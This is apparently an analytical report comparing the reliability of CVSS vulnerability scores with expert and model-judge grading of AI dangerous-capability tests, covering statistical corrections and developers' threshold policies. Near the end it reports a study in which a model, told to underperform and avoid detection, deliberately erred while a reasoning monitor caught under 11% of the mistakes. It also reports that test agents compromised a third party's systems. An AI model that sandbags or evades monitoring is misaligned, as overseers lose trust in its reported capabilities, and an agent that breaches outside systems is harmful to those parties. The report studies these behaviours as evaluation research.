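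If the measured success rate with the same judge is 5%, the formula gives (0.05 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8, or −6.25%. A judge that wrongly flags 10% of failures should produce a rate of at least about 10% even if the model never succeeds. A result of 5% is either luck or a sign that the judge makes fewer false flags on these answers than on those used to measure its error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cuts off values outside the range from 0% to 100%. That is sensible arithmetic, but a developer who then reports a reassuring 0% may be hiding a faulty measurement.

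The method is weakest when successes are rare, because most flags are then false. If 2% of 1,000 answers are real successes, this judge flags 18 of them along with 98 failures. Overestimating its specificity by one percentage point would raise the corrected success rate from 2% to about 3.2%.

Evaluators also have to estimate a judge's error rates, which they do by comparing the judge with experts on a calibration set. Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty in those estimates in the confidence interval. Suppose the judge that reports a 20% success rate has graded 1,000 answers. If evaluators knew its error rates exactly, the corrected rate of 12.5% would have a margin of about plus or minus 3 points. If they estimate the error rates from 50 real successes and 50 real failures, the margin grows to nearly 10 points, and the confidence interval runs from 3% to 22%. Almost all of the extra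 uncertainty comes from the specificity. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the mix of calibration items to suit the test. Here that means about four failures for every success, which reduces the margin to about 8 points.

In a comparison that used outside security firms' severity grades as the reference, Claude's grades had a sensitivity of 90% (170 of 189) and a specificity of 92% (1,547 of 1,679) for critical flaws. If Claude rated 30% of a new batch critical, correcting for these error rates would give 27%, while a starting figure of 5% would give −3.5%. Neither corrected figure should be trusted for Claude's unreviewed findings, because Anthropic selected which findings were included in the comparison.

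*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) measures error rates of this kind for CVSS, though for a different question. It treats a medium or high score as a positive test for whether attackers exploit a flaw. Sensitivity was 97% in one dataset, but in every dataset more than half of the unexploited flaws also scored medium or high. With specificity below 0.5, the denominator in Rogan and Gladen's formula is also below 0.5, so the correction more than doubles any error in the observed rate.

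### When error rates change from model to model

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every new model would save a lot of expert time, but it works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on all models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this assumption on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark with an answer key. Two model judges graded answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

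Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction. This value is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading Qwen's answers but only 0.09 when grading Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind. The confidence interval ran from 19 to 49 points behind, so it would not have revealed the mistake.

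Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends that evaluators report the judge's quality for each model and make weaker claims if that quality is low or differs between models. The questions were ordinary biology, and better judges may do better. But uneven judging is a greater risk for dangerous-capability items, because a judge that grades an older model's simple answers well may misjudge a newer model's fluent, detailed ones.

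If successes are rare, regrading the flagged answers usually works better than statistically correcting the number of flags. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 answers as successes. Experts regrade all 50 and find 40 real successes, then regrade a random 200 of the other 950 and find 2 that the judge missed. That suggests 9 or 10 misses among the 950, for a total of about 50 successes, or 5%. The number of misses is uncertain and could be anywhere from 2 to about 30, but the experts have identified 42 specific answers as successes.

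### Estimating errors without a reference label

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method needs no reference label. They developed it to estimate how accurate individual clinicians were when nobody knew the patients' true condition. It estimates the true labels and each labeller's error rates together, using only the pattern of agreement between labellers.

Imagine three graders and 2,000 answers, half of them real successes. Grader A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 70% of the time, on successes and failures alike. They make their mistakes independently. The evaluator sees only the first two columns of this table:

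| Who flags the answer | Answers | Real successes among them |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 450 | 441 |
| A and one other | 420 | 378 |
| Only A | 130 | 81 |
| B and C, but not A | 130 | 49 |
| Only B or only C | 420 | 42 |
| Nobody | 450 | 9 |

The calculation runs in a loop:

1. Start with the majority vote as a first guess at the true labels.
2. Measure each grader against that guess. A matches it 87% of the time, and B and C match it 79% of the time.
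3. Use those rates to work out how likely each answer is to be a success. For an answer that only A flags, the odds are (0.87 / 0.13) × (0.21 / 0.79)², or about 0.47, which is a probability of 32%.
4. Measure the graders again, counting such an answer as 32% of a success, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Each round shifts a little more weight to A. After seven rounds, the probability for answers that only A flags passes 50%, and it settles at 62% (81 out of 130). The estimated accuracies settle at 90% for A and 70% for each of the other two graders, which is enough for A's label to overrule theirs when they both disagree with it. The resulting labels are right 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the majority vote.

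The model fails when graders share mistakes. Suppose that C copies B, so the two agree on every answer. Because the model assumes that graders make errors independently, it can fit this perfect agreement only if B and C are always right. It therefore estimates that B and C are 100% accurate and that A is 66% accurate, even though A is the best of the three.

Copying is an extreme case, but milder forms of dependence between raters are common in both fields. CNAs and the NVD can read each other's scores. Most of the participants in Wunder and colleagues' survey chose the wrong Scope for both cross-site scripting flaws, and the model would tend to treat a shared misreading like this as the correct answer. Jin and colleagues compared their main AI judge with five others. On defence transcripts, though not on harm responses, four of the five agreed with the main judge slightly more closely than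 it agreed with experts. Adding judges that make the same mistakes increases the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer.

The method also needs more than two labellers. Two graders choosing between two labels produce only four counts, too few to estimate the success rate and four separate error rates. Most CVE records have one or two scores, so the method doesn't work for them without further assumptions.

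Johnson, Lagerström and colleagues applied a similar model to older vulnerability data in *Can the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Be Trusted?* (2016), cited by *A Historical and Statistical Study of the Software Vulnerability Landscape* (2021). They estimated the true CVSS ratings and the error rates of five databases together, and found the NVD the most accurate. If the smaller databases sometimes followed the NVD, the model would have overestimated the NVD's accuracy. There seems to be no published use of Dawid and Skene's method on dangerous-capability items. Jin and colleagues' three experts would be enough labellers, but 50 items of each kind are few for estimating three people's error rates.

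### Combining a few expert grades with many judge grades

Expert grades are accurate but scarce, and a model judge's grades are plentiful but biased. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the experts to measure the judge's average error and the judge to cover the remaining items:

estimate = judge's rate on all answers + (experts' rate − judge's rate) on the sample both graded

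Suppose the judge flags 20% of 1,000 answers. Experts grade a random 100 of them and flag 14, while the judge flags 22 of the same 100. The judge's rate is 8 percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 20% − 8%, or 12%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that this method corrects the judge's average bias without modeling its sensitivity and specificity.

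A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 the judge's labels have no effect. The method sets λ to the value that gives the narrowest interval, so a poor judge gets little weight. In the example, the judge flagged more of the sample (22%) than of the whole set (20%), which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many successes. With λ = 0.55, the estimate is 14% − 0.55 × (22% − 20%) = 12.9%.

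The table compares the methods for the judge from earlier, whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, when the true success rate is 12.5%. Experts have graded a random 100 of the 1,000 answers.

| Method | Expected result | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 20% | ± 2.5 points |
| Experts alone, on 100 answers | 12.5% | ± 6.5 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 12.5% | ± 8 points |
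| PPI | 12.5% | ± 6.5 points |
| PPI++ | 12.5% | ± 5 points |

Using the judge's grades alone gives the narrowest margin of error, but the estimate is wrong. Rogan and Gladen's correction does worse than using expert grades alone, and plain PPI does no better. Lee and colleagues worked out when their version of the correction beats expert grades alone. With this judge, it does so only if the true success rate is between about 17% and 83%, even if the judge can grade an unlimited number of answers. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 0.85, the correction never beats expert grades alone.

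Current judges often don't meet that standard on hard material. Lee and colleagues tested seven on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None met it, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini met it. The correction removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena, but the average confidence interval for a model's win rate was still 18 to 27 points wide.

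*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) describes an attempt to use an AI judge more selectively. GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68% of comparisons between chatbots, so the researchers trained a second program to predict, from the text alone, which comparisons GPT-5.2 and the humans would agree on. A similar filter for biology answers would need many expert grades to train on, which evaluators lack.

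PPI's correction goes wrong when it is reused at a different success rate, while Rogan and Gladen's formula goes wrong when the judge's error rates change. The judge in the table is 7.5 points too high on a model that succeeds 12.5% of the time. On a model that succeeds 40% of the time, it flags 42% of answers and is only 2 points too high. Reusing PPI's 7.5-point correction on the second model would give 34.5%, while Rogan and Gladen's formula would still give 40%.

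The safest course is to have experts grade a fresh random sample from each new model and use PPI++. In Fiedler's biology test, this put the right model ahead but estimated the gap at 13 to 15 points, when it was actually 4.8. The sample also has to be drawn independently of earlier results. Most PPI work assumes this, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), though newer versions relax it. Evaluators who send experts only the answers that look alarming would break the assumption unless they record each answer's chance of selection and adjust for it.

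Published uses of PPI in AI evaluation mostly concern chatbot quality, and none seems to involve dangerous-capability items. Nobody seems to have applied it to CVE scores either, although they would suit it well. NIST could score a random sample of each CNA's records and use it to correct that CNA's average. Forty records from each of 458 CNAs would be at most 18,320 records, less than half the number NIST enriched in 2025. Each CNA would need its own sample because VulDB and Oracle, for example, differ from the NVD in completely different ways.

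### When the offset depends on severity

PPI estimates one average offset. Subtracting it can correct the average for the set the sample came from, even if the offset varies a great deal within that set. The same correction may be wrong for a different model's average or for a single transcript.

Jin and colleagues' judge had an average offset of 23.8 points on defence transcripts, but 17, 31 and 40 points on those it called safe, borderline and unsafe. Imagine two models, one with only safe transcripts and one with equal numbers of borderline and unsafe transcripts:

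| | Judge's average | After subtracting 23.8 | After subtracting each group's own offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with safe transcripts | 90 | 66.2 | 73 |
| Model with borderline and unsafe transcripts | 60 | 36.2 | 24.5 |

Subtracting a constant from both scores makes the safer model look too dangerous and the more dangerous one look too safe. It also cannot change the 30-point gap between them, which the experts would put at nearly 50.

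Subtracting a separate offset for each group is better, but the groups must be known for every transcript. An evaluator can therefore group transcripts by the judge's verdict. The experts' verdict showed an even steeper trend, but it can't be used because the experts saw only 50 transcripts. The judge called only 8 of those 50 unsafe, and if the gaps vary as much within that group as they do overall, the 40-point offset is uncertain by about 18 points either way. An evaluator planning such a correction should give the experts extra transcripts that the judge called unsafe, to reduce this uncertainty.

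Jin and colleagues applied a more flexible correction to their harm scores, the clearest example of one on dangerous-capability items. They used isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls from the judge's scores to the experts' scores, so a response that the judge scored higher can't end up with a lower corrected score. The 12 models' average harm scores ranged from 69.3 to 78.0 before the correction and from 51.5 to 56.1 afterwards, so the models look less dangerous and more alike. Their ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

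The researchers still treat the uncorrected scores as their main results and use them only for ranking. That caution seems right, because the correction curve is based on only 50 responses and makes the same adjustment for every model, even though the judge was biased towards answers from its own GPT family.

### Settling disagreements by discussion

Every method that uses a reference label needs experts to have agreed on one. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have resolved their disagreement through an agreed procedure. The usual procedure is adjudication, in which graders who disagree compare their reasons or a senior colleague decides.

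Adjudication works well when one grader has noticed something the other missed. The NVD lowered its score for a curl flaw from 9.8 to 5.9 after Stenberg complained, because he could explain the code. The NVD's audits allow a similar but slower exchange, since a CNA that gets poor results can publish more details or change its ratings. Discussion can also improve the rules themselves. After Zhang and colleagues presented their findings to the group that maintains CVSS, the group began expanding its official FAQ to cover differences in scoring, which could prevent future disagreements rather than fix a single record.

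Adjudicators normally look only at items on which graders disagree, so they never see a mistake that both graders made. Suppose two graders are each wrong on 10% of items. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18% of items, and perfect adjudication leaves only 1% wrong. If instead both mislabel the same 5% of items and their other mistakes are independent, they disagree on only about 9%. This looks like an improvement, but more than 5% of the final labels are wrong. An evaluator can detect these shared mistakes by also sending a random sample of the agreed items to a third expert.

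Graders should record their own labels before they discuss the items. Labels recorded afterwards are not independent, so a kappa calculated from them would be a poor measure of how hard the items were. Discussion may also favour the most senior or most stubborn grader. In a biological test, the grader who gives way might be the only specialist in the relevant technique.

### Keeping the disagreement

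Some disagreements shouldn't be settled, because each label is right for somebody. CVSS, however, aims to produce the same score no matter who does the scoring. Users seem to accept that it falls short of that aim. In Wunder and colleagues' survey, 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

One alternative is to publish the whole distribution of labels. The Open edX flaw, which 97 people scored, would then be labeled 51% medium, 32% high and 11% critical, with the rest lower. A hospital that patches anything with a reasonable chance of being critical could act on the 11%, and a small business could treat the flaw as medium. Before it cut back on second scores, the NVD did something similar on a small scale by showing its own score next to the CNA's.

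The same idea would give a fuller account of a dangerous-capability test. Suppose three experts grade 100 answers. All three flag 5 answers, two flag another 6, and only one flags another 9. The success rate is 11% by majority vote, 12% if each answer counts in proportion to its flags, 5% if the experts must be unanimous, and 20% if one flag is enough. A developer that publishes only the 11% leaves out the nine answers that only one expert considered dangerous. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, published each expert's average.

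However, a distribution from three people is very rough. If two of three experts flag an answer, the share of all qualified experts who would flag it could be anywhere from about 10% to 99%. A distribution also doesn't show why people disagreed. Keeping both scores makes sense for the runC flaw, where each may be right for different machines. But the split over Scope for Open edX came largely from people misapplying the rules, so keeping every label there would preserve their mistakes.

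## Where stakes and expertise break the comparison

Vulnerability scoring is worth studying because there is so little direct evidence about AI grading. Tens of thousands of CVE records have two scores, whereas the most detailed study of experts grading chemical and biological material had three experts and 100 items. The work is also similar, since in both fields an expert reads a technical text, imagines what an attacker could do with it, and chooses a label that other people will act on. If analysts often misapply a published rulebook that a standing committee maintains, graders with a newer and less tested one probably do too.

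The objection to the comparison is that an agreement rate depends on the people, items and rules that produced it, and nearly all of these differ between CVE scoring and AI grading. Some of the differences should make AI grading more reliable than CVE scoring, and others less.

### Why the rates don't carry over

CNAs and the NVD gave different scores to 61% of the records both had scored. This rate can't be used to estimate how often two graders would disagree about pass or fail, because CVSS allows 101 scores and so gives analysts many more ways to differ. Two graders who chose pass or fail by tossing coins would disagree only 50% of the time.

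Even going from four labels to two changes what an agreement rate means. Suppose an analyst picks the right one of four severity bands 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Two such analysts agree 0.6² + 0.4² / 3, or about 41% of the time, which matches the average in the survey of CVSS users. Two pass/fail graders who are also right 60% of the time agree 0.6² + 0.4², or 52% of the time. That rate is higher but barely above the 50% expected by chance, whereas 41% is well above the 25% expected from random choice among four bands. CVE agreement rates therefore look too pessimistic for pass/fail grading before a correction for chance, and may look too optimistic after one.

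Prevalence also changes faster in AI testing. Within a year, a new model can make successes on a test frequent where they had been rare, and the same two graders can then agree less often. The tests change too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, retires two of the company's three tests of biological design and introduces three new ones. An agreement rate measured on last year's model and test may be a poor guide to this year's, so the CVE practice of pooling many years of records is too optimistic a precedent for AI grading.

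Someone grading a model sees its whole answer, while a CVE analyst often works from a sentence or two. Graders may also have more time per item, since NIST's staff enrich tens of thousands of records a year and a capability test might produce a few hundred answers. For both reasons, disagreement over CVE labels should overstate how much graders would disagree. The advantage in time is less certain, however, because McCaslin and colleagues report that in-house teams and outside evaluators often work under intense pressure to meet commercial release dates.

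### Whether the same causes are at work

Much of the disagreement over CVEs comes from descriptions that lack detail. This should be less of a problem when graders have a full answer, but sometimes the model refuses to answer. An evaluator then has to decide what to infer from the refusal about the model's ability. OpenAI counts refusals as successes, which raised Astra's score from 55.8% to 63.1% on 322 virology questions and from 41.4% to 45.4% on 108 open-ended questions about laboratory protocols.

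This rule resembles the NVD's policy of assuming the worst when a vendor withholds details. It prevents a model from looking safe by declining to answer, but any resulting error overstates the model's ability, and the error grows as models refuse more. OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in some of Astra's scores to its safety training rather than to greater ability.

Rules for grading AI capabilities can also be unclear. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that the threshold could be read as requiring AI to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, or only to double researchers' productivity. The second is a lower bar if extra research effort brings diminishing returns. Two assessors with the same evidence could have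 reached opposite verdicts, just as analysts disagreed about whether the runC flaw required privileges. Anthropic fixed the wording in April 2026, a few weeks after publishing it. CVSS has had years of such corrections and many users still find Scope unclear, so unclear rules are probably a bigger problem for AI evaluations than the CVE record suggests.

Threat assumptions differ between developers too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its High threshold in biology on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses the best AI models of 2023 as the comparison and assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates. The attacker in the study by Jin and colleagues has general scientific literacy and no laboratory. The same answer could be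 a serious danger in one of these scenarios and useless in another, so two graders could grade it differently and both be right. CVSS at least gives everyone the same instruction to assume a reasonable worst case. The CVE record therefore understates the disagreement to expect between companies, but perhaps overstates it for graders inside one company, who all work from the same scenario.

Incentives also differ, though they are harder to document. A software vendor has a reason to understate a flaw's severity and its finder has a reason to overstate it, so their biases partly offset each other. An AI developer usually chooses the tests, interprets the results and sells the model. A developer that finds a dangerous capability may also have to divert computing power and pause research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's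 new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the workloads it monitors, and that many research workloads were still paused.

OpenAI announced the finding anyway, which counts against the simplest version of this worry. McCaslin and colleagues give examples of companies testing several variants of a model on ordinary benchmarks or comparing it with a competitor's outdated scores, but they present the same behaviour in safety testing as a future possibility. The comparison with the CVE record is too optimistic here, mainly because AI testing lacks a second party with the opposite motive.

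### One wrong grade among thousands, or among ten

Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws to patch, and 100 of them are in the wrong severity band. It will fix some too early and others too late. Most of these delays do no harm, and the company can reorder its list when a maintainer objects to a rating or attackers start exploiting a flaw. One flaw rated too low can still be disastrous for whoever is attacked through it, but no single score decides what happens to the whole list.

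A capability threshold can reduce a whole test to one decision about severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In a hypothetical test of ten tasks, a model reaches the threshold if it is graded as passing at least five. The model truly passes four, and each grade has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

The test will record this model, which truly passes four of the ten tasks, as reaching the threshold of five about 34% of the time. The grader has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of keeping all four real passes and a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of turning at least one of the six failures into a pass, so both happen 31% of the time. The other 3 points come from cases in which the grader misses a real pass but adds at least two false ones. By the same method, the test misses a model that truly passes five tasks about 27% of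 the time.

If three graders each err independently 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

| Tasks truly passed | Chance of recording five or more, one grader | Chance with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 1% |
| 4 | 34% | 14% |
| 5 | 73% | 88% |
| 6 | 92% | 99% |

The improvement depends on the graders making different mistakes. If all the errors come from a bad rubric, all three graders repeat them and the error rate stays at 34%. If the rubric causes about half the errors, the vote lowers the rate to about 25%.

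More tasks also help. On a test of 100 tasks with a threshold of 50, a single grader's errors would lift a model that truly passes 40 tasks to the threshold less than 1% of the time. But a model that truly passes 49 would still be graded as reaching it about 46% of the time. A longer test narrows the range in which grading errors decide the result but doesn't eliminate it. A 10% error rate that does little harm in a patching queue can therefore be far too high for a threshold, and relying on the CVE experience would lead to overestimates of how much error users can tolerate.

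### What each mistake costs

The two possible mistakes are unlikely to be equally harmful. If a developer misses a dangerous capability, it may release a model without adequate safeguards, and it can't take the model back if it has published the weights. A false alarm delays the release and restricts legitimate users. For instance, OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks could interrupt defensive security work.

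A developer that wants to minimise the expected cost should take precautions whenever

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

where p is the probability that the model has the capability. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile once p exceeds 1/21, or about 5%.

In the ten-task test, the developer could lower its threshold for acting from five recorded passes to four. With one grader, the chance of missing a model that truly passes five would then fall from 27% to 5%. But the chance of a false alarm would rise from 34% to 80% for a model that truly passes four, and from 12% to 42% for one that truly passes three.

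The vulnerability record is a fairly good guide to this trade-off. The NVD leans towards caution when facts are missing, so it keeps producing inflated scores that some maintainers have stopped taking seriously. People could also stop taking dangerous-capability tests seriously if every new model exceeds their thresholds. Announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't use those tests to argue that risks are low. It added that passing them isn't strong evidence of high risk either.

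Zhang and colleagues advise organisations that combine CVSS scores from several sources to adopt explicit rules for choosing between them when they conflict. An AI evaluation whose total is near the threshold needs such a rule even more, and needs it before anyone knows the total. Otherwise, someone can pick whichever grader gives the more convenient answer.

### What developers do near a threshold

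OpenAI and Anthropic take precautions before they are sure that a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. It tightened security, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new requirements. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the threshold.

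The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. While the result was uncertain, the company continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. After putting new safety requirements in place, it restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework.

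OpenAI's biology rating of Astra was also precautionary. The model exceeded the company's "indicative thresholds" on three of four tests, and OpenAI treats it as High while noting that laboratory studies may change that conclusion. Astra did not exceed the threshold on the fourth test, a set of 108 open-ended protocol questions. That threshold, 54%, is the 80th percentile of scores from 19 scientists. It lies between the fourth- and fifth-highest scores, so recruiting one or two different scientists could have changed it.

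Astra scored 45.4% on that test, with refusals counted as successes, which is nine or ten questions short of the threshold. If about one in six of the answers marked wrong were actually correct, grading errors would explain the whole gap. Such errors would have mattered little in this case, because OpenAI had already decided to treat the model as High.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. It also called for a safety margin in testing, but Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that its methods couldn't confidently predict that margin. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the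 thresholds. By February 2026, Anthropic had found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and said it had applied the stricter safeguards in unclear cases.

Anthropic's current policy, from July 2026, says the company can't specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy instead calls for a strong overall argument that the risks are low. One disputed grade then matters much less than in the ten-task example, which overstates the problem for companies that weigh many kinds of evidence.

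This makes the final judgement hard to check. Anyone can trace a disputed CVSS score to a rating such as Privileges Required, but a judgement based on an overall argument isn't calculated with an equation. Neither company's policy documents report how often two qualified people would reach the same verdict. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

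### Few graders with similar training

Two studies of CVSS recruited 196 and 389 participants, but graders for weapons-related items are much scarcer. Anthropic defines its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons by reference to world-leading specialists, and suggests that there are hundreds of them. Someone who grades a new design probably needs similar knowledge. They must also be willing to do the work and have permission to see the material, and ideally they would have no financial tie to the developer.

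The most dangerous answers are the ones the fewest people can grade. Easier items allow a wider choice of experts. SecureBio, for example, recruited 36 virology experts to set a human baseline for its troubleshooting questions.

A shortage of specialist graders matters less if those available are very good. They may understand an answer far better than a typical CVSS user understands unfamiliar software, in which case the CVE record makes grading look less reliable than it is. But the CVSS experiments give only mixed evidence that more experienced raters are more accurate.

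Similarity is the greater concern. Specialists in a narrow field often trained in the same few laboratories and read the same papers, so they may share mistaken beliefs, such as that a certain step is impossible without years of practice. Their average score then improves very little as the panel grows. If each grader's errors have variance σ² and any two graders' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error in the average of n graders has variance

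σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

If graders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, three graders are worth only 1.5 independent ones, ten are worth about 1.8, and no panel is worth more than two. A kappa or ICC calculated from their grades would not show this.

Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with weapons-related items. A test would require a panel with varied training, a panel with similar training, and a trustworthy set of correct answers to compare them with. The closest evidence comes from CVSS, where most survey participants chose the same wrong Scope for two flaws. But the three specialists in the study by Jin and colleagues differed considerably over how far answers went beyond public knowledge, so similar expertise doesn't guarantee agreement.

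An evaluator could reduce the risk of shared mistakes by choosing graders from different fields, such as a virologist, an aerosol engineer and a former weapons inspector. They would probably agree less often than three virologists, but their combined verdict might well be better. The CVE record gives too optimistic a picture here because it draws on a far more varied group, including maintainers who know the code and customers who have to patch it.

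### Items that outsiders can't see

Anyone can read a CVE record and object to it, as people did with the Webmin and curl flaws. When a dangerous-capability item is confidential, only people with access can notice that its answer key is wrong. Extrapolating from CVE records therefore overestimates how many errors in confidential answer keys someone will eventually catch.

Developers can partly make up for this. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers share details too hazardous to publish with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in their report. Anthropic commits to noting every redaction in its public risk reports and to sharing the unredacted versions with at least 200 employees.

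Its policy automatically requires an outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are significant. The trust that helps oversee the company can also request one. The reviewers have 30 days to comment. They receive the evaluations' results, but not necessarily the individual answers and grades, so they could miss a faulty rubric.

Secrecy also protects test questions that aren't hazardous, since a question may become worthless once it enters a model's training data. A CVE record, by contrast, stays just as useful however many people read it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses publicly known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might already have seen the material, so it built an internal version with 20 newer flaws.

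Emmerson and colleagues instead used 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and released their code and data, so that people who disagree with their choices can change them. Users of their dashboard can switch from a model's average safety score to its worst result on each item, which lowers the scores of the 18 models by 14 to 37 points. Readers of a typical company report can't make that comparison. To limit the effect of memorised questions, the researchers scored the models only on altered versions. Jin and colleagues released their framework and item-level scores but restricted access to the dangerous prompts and answers.

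### Checking a grade against reality

An evaluator who doubts that an exploit works can run it. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. Graders did not have to estimate whether these attacks would succeed, so disagreement over CVE severity overstates how much AI graders would disagree about whether an exploit works.

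OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so even after the attacks are run, somebody still has to decide how many systems that means and which ones count. Testing can also be dangerous. According to OpenAI, agents attempting ExploitGym compromised the systems of a third party. The Hugging Face incident, as it is known, is named after the company that hosts AI models and datasets, and it involved a different model from Astra.

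An execution check is also valid only if the model is trying. CVE scoring doesn't have this problem, because a software flaw doesn't behave differently when someone is grading it. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the researchers also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment doesn't show that Astra would underperform unprompted, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI says that evaluators facing this problem should bring out the model's full ability or use a conservative upper bound.

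Nobody can ethically run the equivalent of an exploit for biological weapons, so evaluators have to rely on partial substitutes, such as trials in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with harmless materials. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial but found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models become available before such studies finish.

Another option is to test predictions about existing experiments. One test in Astra's system card involves predicting how well variants of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, will package their genetic material. Laboratory measurements can show whether such predictions are right without anyone building a weapon, but the test covers only a narrow part of what an attacker would need.

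Graders will therefore discover mistakes in biological grades much less often than the CVE record suggests. If an analyst underrates a software flaw, a working exploit may prove the mistake within weeks, and the analyst can raise the score. But no safe experiment could show that a panel was wrong to decide that a model's plan for a pathogen would fail.
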